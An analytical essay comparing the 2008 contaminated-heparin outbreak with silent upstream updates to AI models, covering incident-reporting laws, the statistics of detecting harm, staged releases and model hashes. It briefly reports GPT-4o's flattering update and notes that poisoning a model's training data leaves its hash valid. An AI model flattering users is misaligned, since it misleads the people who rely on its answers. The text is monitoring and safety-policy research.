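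In the United States, the FDA allows manufacturers of AI devices to submit a change-control plan describing the changes they expect to make, such as retraining on new data, and how they will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The agency's non-binding guidance recommends that plans explain how users will learn about updates. The plan covers only changes the manufacturer intends to make, so an unexpected update to a supplier's model would fall outside it.

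California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Developers of the largest models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. It covers, for example, deaths or injuries after someone steals a model's weights or the developer loses control of the model, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which generally means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. Developers must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one, but not for smaller updates.

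The strongest duty to inform customers comes from a cybersecurity law. Since 11 September 2026, makers of digital products sold in the EU have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. They must also tell affected users. A commercial product compromised by a tampered package like LiteLLM could fall under this law, but a model that merely starts giving worse answers would not.

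| Rules | Who must report | Time limit | Must customers hear about changes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider | 2 to 15 days | Only if the supply contract requires it |
| EU AI Act and code, most capable general-purpose models | Model provider | 2 to 15 days under the code | Current documentation must be available |
| FDA device rules | Manufacturers, importers and hospitals | 30 days for manufacturers, 5 if urgent | Recommended in change-control plans |
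| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | 15 days, 24 hours if danger is imminent | Public report on new or substantially modified models |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of digital products | 24 hours for a first warning | Affected users must hear about security problems |

None of these rules gives customers a general right to hear about every change in a model's behaviour. This gap may help explain why Abraham and Bucknall found such uneven disclosure in their Silent Updates Scorecard.

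Suppose an update to a hosted model caused an American pharmacy's chatbot to recommend wrong doses, and 20 customers in different states fell ill. SB 53 would probably not require a report, because the harm was not catastrophic and nobody lost control of the model. The FDA's rules would apply only if the chatbot counted as a medical device. If the customers were European, the model provider might have to report the illnesses under the AI Act, but it would first have to learn about them, most likely from the pharmacy.

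### The case for compulsory reporting

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends combining compulsory reports from developers with voluntary reports from users. It argues mainly that a regulator cannot list every possible harm in advance, whereas reports can reveal harms nobody expected. Reports can also show that several products share a weakness, which a company that sees only its own complaints would miss. The heparin case supports both points, since no regulator was looking for OSCS and the early reports were scattered among suppliers and hospitals.

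The most obvious objection is cost. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge an estimate that a US system for reporting cyber incidents will cost billions of dollars over ten years, but they reply that the benefits probably far exceed this because cyberattacks do so much damage. That reply is weak because only the damage that reporting would prevent counts as a benefit. Their point that companies pay to report only when something goes wrong is more persuasive, though a company still has to monitor its product to know when that happens.

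Coleman and Pencina (2025), in *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, want to limit the cost of monitoring by covering only AI medical devices that are both unpredictable and risky for patients. They note that the FDA has limited legal power and too few staff to do much more. For some devices, they suggest repeating the manufacturer's original tests at intervals that grow longer as the device proves stable. This is sensible for gradual changes, but a supplier can replace a base model at any time. A good record gives little protection against such a change, just as decades of heparin use gave little protection when OSCS entered the supply.

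One of the California report's suggestions for reducing the burden has a similar problem. It would exempt developers from some compulsory reporting if they test their models enough before release. Baxter's contaminated heparin had passed its release tests, and an exemption like this could remove the duty to report in exactly the cases where the tests had missed something.

Privacy is a more difficult objection. Bommasani and colleagues argue that most of the information they want companies to disclose is not personal, but accept that detailed usage data might be. Chat transcripts can contain medical or family details, and they are often the best evidence of what went wrong. Coleman and Pencina suggest that hospitals share only anonymous summaries of device performance. Such summaries would often be enough to detect a problem, though perhaps not to explain it. CDC's comparison of dialysis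 clinics depended mainly on which company's heparin each clinic used, and counting complaints by model snapshot would similarly not require transcripts.

Critics also worry that users might report trivial problems or organise campaigns against a company they dislike. Bommasani and colleagues therefore recommend starting with a narrow definition of a reportable event and widening it later. But a narrow definition could exclude unfamiliar harms, which are the main reason for having the system. CDC's broad case definition avoided this problem in the heparin outbreak. A reasonable compromise is to keep the compulsory category narrow and let users report anything, provided that somebody has the staff to analyse the reports.

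Even when reports are compulsory, people may not file them or fill them in properly. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence of poor compliance with compulsory reporting of vaccine reactions, and suggest legal protection for those who report promptly. The missing dates in the FDA's device database are another sign of this problem.

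## How far the comparison holds

Even if everyone filed complete reports on time, the reports would reveal some kinds of harm far better than others. The lesson for AI companies and regulators therefore depends on which harms they expect, and people could reasonably draw three different conclusions from the heparin episode.

### Three ways to read the episode

The most optimistic conclusion is that reports can reveal faults no test was designed to find. Nobody was looking for OSCS in 2007, but patients' reactions led investigators to it. A nurse can report a collapse without any idea of its cause, whereas a laboratory needs some idea of what to test for. Dai and colleagues argue that, with AI too, individual reports bring out "unknown unknowns", because developers cannot foresee all the ways people will use a system. Bommasani and colleagues hold a similar view.

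*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. The monitors still caught most incidents, and some of those people may have been the companies' own engineers, but 38.3 per cent is a large share for services that are so easy to monitor automatically.

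One could also conclude that the reports came late and depended on luck, so companies and regulators should concentrate on stopping bad material upstream. OSCS had been in the supply for 20 months when the St. Louis hospital contacted the FDA, and the hospital noticed a pattern because four children in one unit had reacted. The US Department of Health and Human Services took roughly this position on drugs. In comments that GAO printed, it called the episode a "clarion call" to improve ingredient tests, quality controls and information about supply chains. By 2010 the FDA was also directing some of its import sampling at ingredients that seemed susceptible to adulteration for profit, which inspectors can do without knowing which adulterant to expect.

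*Inferring sources of substandard and falsified products in pharmaceutical supply chains* (Wickett, Plumlee and colleagues, 2022) adds a mathematical argument for upstream checks. It shows that regulators who test only the medicines on sale cannot work out from the results where the bad ones originated. Suppose two pharmacies each buy half their stock from each of two wholesalers, and 10 per cent of the samples from both pharmacies fail. Each wholesaler might be selling 10 per cent bad stock, or one might be selling 20 per cent and the other none. Or the pharmacies might be spoiling good stock in storage. Testing more samples from the pharmacies would not show which explanation is correct. Complaints about a chatbot similarly leave it unclear whether the fault lies in its base model, its retrieval sources or its instructions.

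Some AI researchers also doubt that complaints are enough. Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, write in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) that user complaints and serious incidents are "unlikely to be sufficient" for monitoring generative AI in health. Dai and colleagues, who favour reporting, concede that luck helped expose GPT-4o's flattery. The answers were funny or alarming enough to spread on X, and likes and reposts showed how many people shared the complaint. Many serious faults affect only a few users or are not striking enough to spread this way.

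Neither group concludes that control belongs mainly upstream. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues want active monitoring after release as well as tests before it. Extending the health department's position from drugs to AI is therefore an inference, with the obvious weakness that the tests that now keep OSCS out of heparin exist because patients reacted to the contaminant.

The most pessimistic conclusion is that AI harms are too varied and too slow to produce a cluster like the heparin one. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) finds that news-based incident databases overrepresent dramatic events relative to chronic or diffuse harms. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) traces part of the problem to definitions, since two of the main databases define an incident as a single event, and one of them requires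 it to be "sudden". *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, adds that emotional dependence and subtle persuasion rarely produce a reportable event.

Reporting rules can have the same gap. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) notes that existing frameworks assess incidents one at a time, so they miss harms that are serious only in aggregate. It cites OpenAI's estimate that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. The estimate does not show that ChatGPT caused these problems, because any group of users that large will include many people who are unwell. For the same reason, it would be very hard to notice if an update made matters slightly worse.

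Mengesha and colleagues' figures show how unstable the counts can be. They searched one database for cases in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. For 2024 they found two entries, describing two instances. For 2025 they found 12 entries, describing between 10,014 and 110,025 instances. Six of the 12 concerned individuals and three concerned safety tests, so nearly all of the total probably comes from the other three, which described large groups of users. The total therefore depends mainly on whether someone has written an entry about a large group.

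Mengesha and colleagues think imperfect data can still support useful analysis, and *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes treating incident counts as a noisy signal of underlying trends. None of these works dismisses monitoring or claims that AI harms cannot form a signal like heparin's.

### Why rare harms stand out

A short calculation shows which harms the optimists are right about and which the pessimists are right about. It uses a standard approximation for independent events and does not come from the AI literature.

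Suppose people use a product N times. A share p₀ of uses normally leads to a particular harm, and an upstream change raises this share to p₁. People report a share r of the harms. The expected number of reports was N × r × p₀ before the change and is N × r × p₁ after it. The earlier number varies by chance with a standard deviation of about √(N × r × p₀). Dividing the increase by this standard deviation gives the strength of the signal:

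signal strength ≈ (p₁ − p₀) × √(N × r / p₀)

The background rate p₀ is in the denominator, so the same number of extra harms gives a weaker signal when the harm was already common. The table compares two changes that each cause 900 extra harms in a million uses. People report one harm in 100.

| | Rare harm | Common harm |
|---|---|---|
| Background rate (p₀) | 0.0001 | 0.05 |
| New rate (p₁) | 0.001 | 0.0509 |
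| Extra harms | 900 | 900 |
| Expected reports before the change | 1 | 500 |
| Expected reports after the change | 10 | 509 |
| Signal strength, in standard deviations | 9 | 0.4 |

If a period normally brings one report, chance will produce ten or more in about one period in nine million. If it normally brings 500, chance will produce 509 or more about 35 per cent of the time, so nobody would notice nine extra reports of a common harm.

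The common harm's signal would reach three standard deviations only if the product had about 56 million uses or people reported more than half of the harms. A record of every harm would give a signal of about four standard deviations. Kaiser and colleagues could find extra complications after heart surgery, where about one patient in eight has a complication anyway, because their hospital recorded complications for every patient. If doctors had reported only one complication in 100 as a suspected heparin reaction, the 46 affected patients would have produced less than half a report on average.

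More data might not help with the common harm, because the calculation assumes that N and r stay the same. Nine extra reports would also result if the share of harms that people report rose from 1 per cent to 1.018 per cent, or if use grew by 1.8 per cent, which a popular chatbot might see in a week. Mengesha and colleagues therefore recommend estimating harm and use separately. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) warns that incident data typically reflect people's reporting habits more than how often harm occurs. The rare harm is much less vulnerable to this problem, since reporting would have to increase tenfold to be mistaken for a rise in the harm.

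Mistaken reports are a bigger threat to detecting the rare harm. If one use in 10,000 leads someone to report this harm when it has not happened, that adds about 100 reports both before and after the change. The expected total then rises only from 101 to 110, and chance alone would produce a total that high about one time in five. Reports can therefore reveal an increase in a rare harm only if complaints of it are also rare, which usually means that people can't easily mistake anything else for it.

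### The conditions that made heparin detectable

Several other circumstances helped investigators find the contaminated heparin. The table compares them with what usually happens after an upstream change in AI. The last column is a judgement based on the incidents and research already described.

| Condition | Heparin in 2008 | AI after an upstream change |
|---|---|---|
| A distinctive harm | Sudden allergic-type reactions, rare with ordinary heparin | Sometimes, but many bad answers look like ordinary mistakes |
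| A short delay | About five minutes on average | From seconds to months |
| A traceable lot | A number on every vial, but seldom in patients' records | Providers can record the snapshot; outsiders often cannot identify it |
| An unaffected comparison group | Clinics using APP's heparin | None, if all users receive the change together |
| Stored samples | Old samples containing OSCS from May 2006 | Exact copies, if the provider keeps them |
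| Someone able to recall it | Baxter | The provider of a hosted model; nobody, once people have downloaded the weights |
| A substitute | APP's heparin, after a delay | Often the previous snapshot |

The comparison with AI is weakest on the first two conditions. OSCS had much the same effect on anyone who reacted to it, whereas one altered base model can cause different harms in different products. If an update made a model slightly worse at arithmetic, an accounting tool might send out wrong invoices and a hospital tool might suggest wrong doses. The companies that make these tools would have little reason to connect their problems. *Designing escalation criteria* notes that EU rules require financial firms to combine technology incidents that share a root cause. A similar rule for AI would help regulators judge how serious a known fault was, but somebody would first have to discover that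 the incidents had the same cause.

The delay varies widely. A programmer may see within seconds that generated code does not run. Around the time of the GPT-4o update, however, people on Reddit were describing relatives who had developed spiritual delusions while using ChatGPT. Dai and colleagues note that many of these cases had already lasted for weeks, so the update could not fully explain them. OpenAI could reverse the update, but it had no single change to reverse for harm that had built up over many conversations.

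Faults that can't be seen in any single case can also take years to develop. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes a nine-year study of models that predict kidney injury. The models continued to rank patients correctly by risk, but their probability estimates became less accurate.

The comparison holds only partly on traceability. A 2023 outbreak in Italy shows how much investigators can learn when the batch is recorded. Bacteria had contaminated a batch of urokinase, a clot-dissolving drug, which four hospitals gave to dialysis patients with catheters. According to *A urokinase-associated outbreak of Ralstonia mannitolilytica bloodstream infections in haemodialysis patients*, 20 of the 59 patients exposed to the batch became infected, compared with none of the 119 who had received no urokinase. The hospitals could also compare exposed patients by number of urokinase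 treatments, and found that 17 of the 29 who had at least 11 became infected, compared with three of the 30 who had fewer.

An AI provider with good logs could do the same analysis by comparing people who used a new snapshot heavily, lightly or not at all. Outside researchers usually could not. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) finds that public incident databases lack the activity logs, system details and information about software tools that investigators need.

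Stored copies of a model are potentially AI's greatest advantage over drugs in this comparison. A laboratory can test an old heparin sample only until it runs out, and doctors could not ethically have given a recovered patient the suspect drug again to see what happened. An AI provider can put the same question to the old and new copies as many times as it likes. If only the new one gives the dangerous answer, the change almost certainly caused it. But the provider needs a record of the original conversation, and keeping such records creates a privacy risk. Sidhu and colleagues add that removing names may not be enough, because researchers have shown that people can sometimes be identified from supposedly anonymous data.

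Recall can also be much faster for a hosted model. OpenAI restored the earlier GPT-4o in about a day, while Baxter's wide recall came six weeks after its first recall, partly because hospitals needed another source of heparin. The previous snapshot is a good substitute because customers have already built their products around it. But it doesn't help if it has the same fault, which is quite possible when the cause is poisoned training data. A rival's model could have the fault too, since it could have learned from the same web pages.

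Contaminated ingredients can reach many products before a recall. GAO reports that the FDA worked with 15 drug and device firms besides Baxter to recall at least 11 drug products and 72 medical devices. A faulty open-weight model could similarly end up in many companies' products, and its developer would have no list of those products.

### Restoring the comparison group

The dialysis study had a comparison group because some clinics used another company's heparin. If a provider gives all its users a new model on the same day, investigators can only compare the periods before and after the change. Anything else that happened at about the same time might then explain the difference, as in Kaiser and colleagues' study of heart surgery.

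A before-and-after comparison is still much better than waiting for someone to notice a problem. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) propose that hospitals decide in advance how large a fall in performance they will tolerate, then test regularly whether the fall has exceeded it. They write that serious harm may already have occurred by the time doctors notice a decline themselves. They also cite a review that found only 9 per cent of AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for monitoring after release. Their proposal covers models that make predictions, such as a diagnosis, but not chatbots. It also requires correct answers to check the predictions against, and hospitals may wait months for these.

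A staged release restores the comparison group. The provider gives the new version to a randomly chosen share of users, keeps everyone else on the old one, and compares the two groups over the same period. A news story or a busy season should affect both groups about equally. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues recommend staged releases for health products, mainly to allow for the time users need to learn a new tool. The idea that staged releases could also recreate the advantage CDC had with heparin is an inference from the two cases.

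A small first stage limits harm but may produce too few reports to reveal it. In the rare-harm example, giving the new version to 5 per cent of users would reduce the extra harms from 900 to 45. But the expected number of reports from those users would be only 0.5, and there is a 61 per cent chance that none of them would report anything. With half the users on the new version, the provider could expect five reports from them and 0.5 from the rest, a noticeable difference, but there would be 450 extra harms. A small first stage therefore needs to last a long time, or the provider has to look for harm actively, for example by reviewing a random sample of conversations.

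Users may also complain more about a version because they know it is new. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, offer a way to allow for this. Suppose a group's share of the reports is β times its share of the users, and its members file at most b times as many reports per harm as the average user. The group's risk of harm is then at least β/b times the average. The method was designed to detect discrimination against groups, but the users of a new version could be treated as a group too. If they are 5 per cent of users and file 10 per cent of the reports, β is 2. If they file at most 25 per cent more reports per harm than average, b is 1.25, and their risk is at least 1.6 times the average. The provider has to assume a value for b because it cannot be calculated from the reports alone.

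Staged releases have other limits. The provider must assign users to groups at random, because enthusiasts who volunteer for a new version will differ from other users. A stage that lasts two weeks will miss a harm that takes three months to develop. If the provider assigns versions request by request, the same person may use both, and nobody can tell which one contributed to a slow harm. Business customers can run their own staged release by moving some of their users to the new version first, but only while the provider still offers the old one.

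In a silent trial, the new version processes real requests but users see only the old version's answers, so no one is exposed to the new version's. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues also list this option. Reviewers can compare both versions' answers to the same requests, but they cannot learn how people would have acted on the new version's answers.

### What a digital fingerprint can show

Drug makers have nothing as exact for checking a product's identity as a hash, or digital fingerprint, the code that Replicate uses to label each deployment. Altering a single number in a file produces a completely different hash, and the method is designed to make it practically impossible to construct another file with the same one. (This is not the kind of fingerprint check used on resellers, which examines a model's answers.)

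A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can calculate the hash of the model's weight file and compare it with the one the developer published. If the hashes match, the hospital has exactly the weights the developer released. A chemical test is less conclusive because it examines only a sample of the drug, and the rest of the lot may differ.

The check is less useful for a hosted model, because customers never receive the file. A model with the same weights can also behave differently if the software running it changes. The compiler fault that affected Claude in August 2025 was in that software, so the hash of the weights would have been the same before and after the fault appeared. Like log-probability tracking, a hash can show that something has changed but not whether the change is harmful.

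Customers also can't use a model's hash to check the data it was trained on. If an attacker adds 250 poisoned documents to that data before training begins, the finished model will still have a valid hash, and customers who check it will correctly conclude that they have the genuine model. The equivalent for heparin would be an unbroken seal on a vial that Baxter had filled with contaminated heparin.

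Developers can calculate a hash for the training data as well as for the model's weights. The data hash would show whether anyone had altered the files since it was calculated, but not whether they were clean to begin with. For a dataset like LAION-5B, which is a list of links, a hash of the list would not reveal that a website's owner had replaced an image without changing its link. An outsider also could not use the two hashes to confirm that a particular dataset produced a particular model, because repeating the training gives different weights. To find out whether the data are harmful, someone still has to examine them, or train a model on them and test how it behaves.
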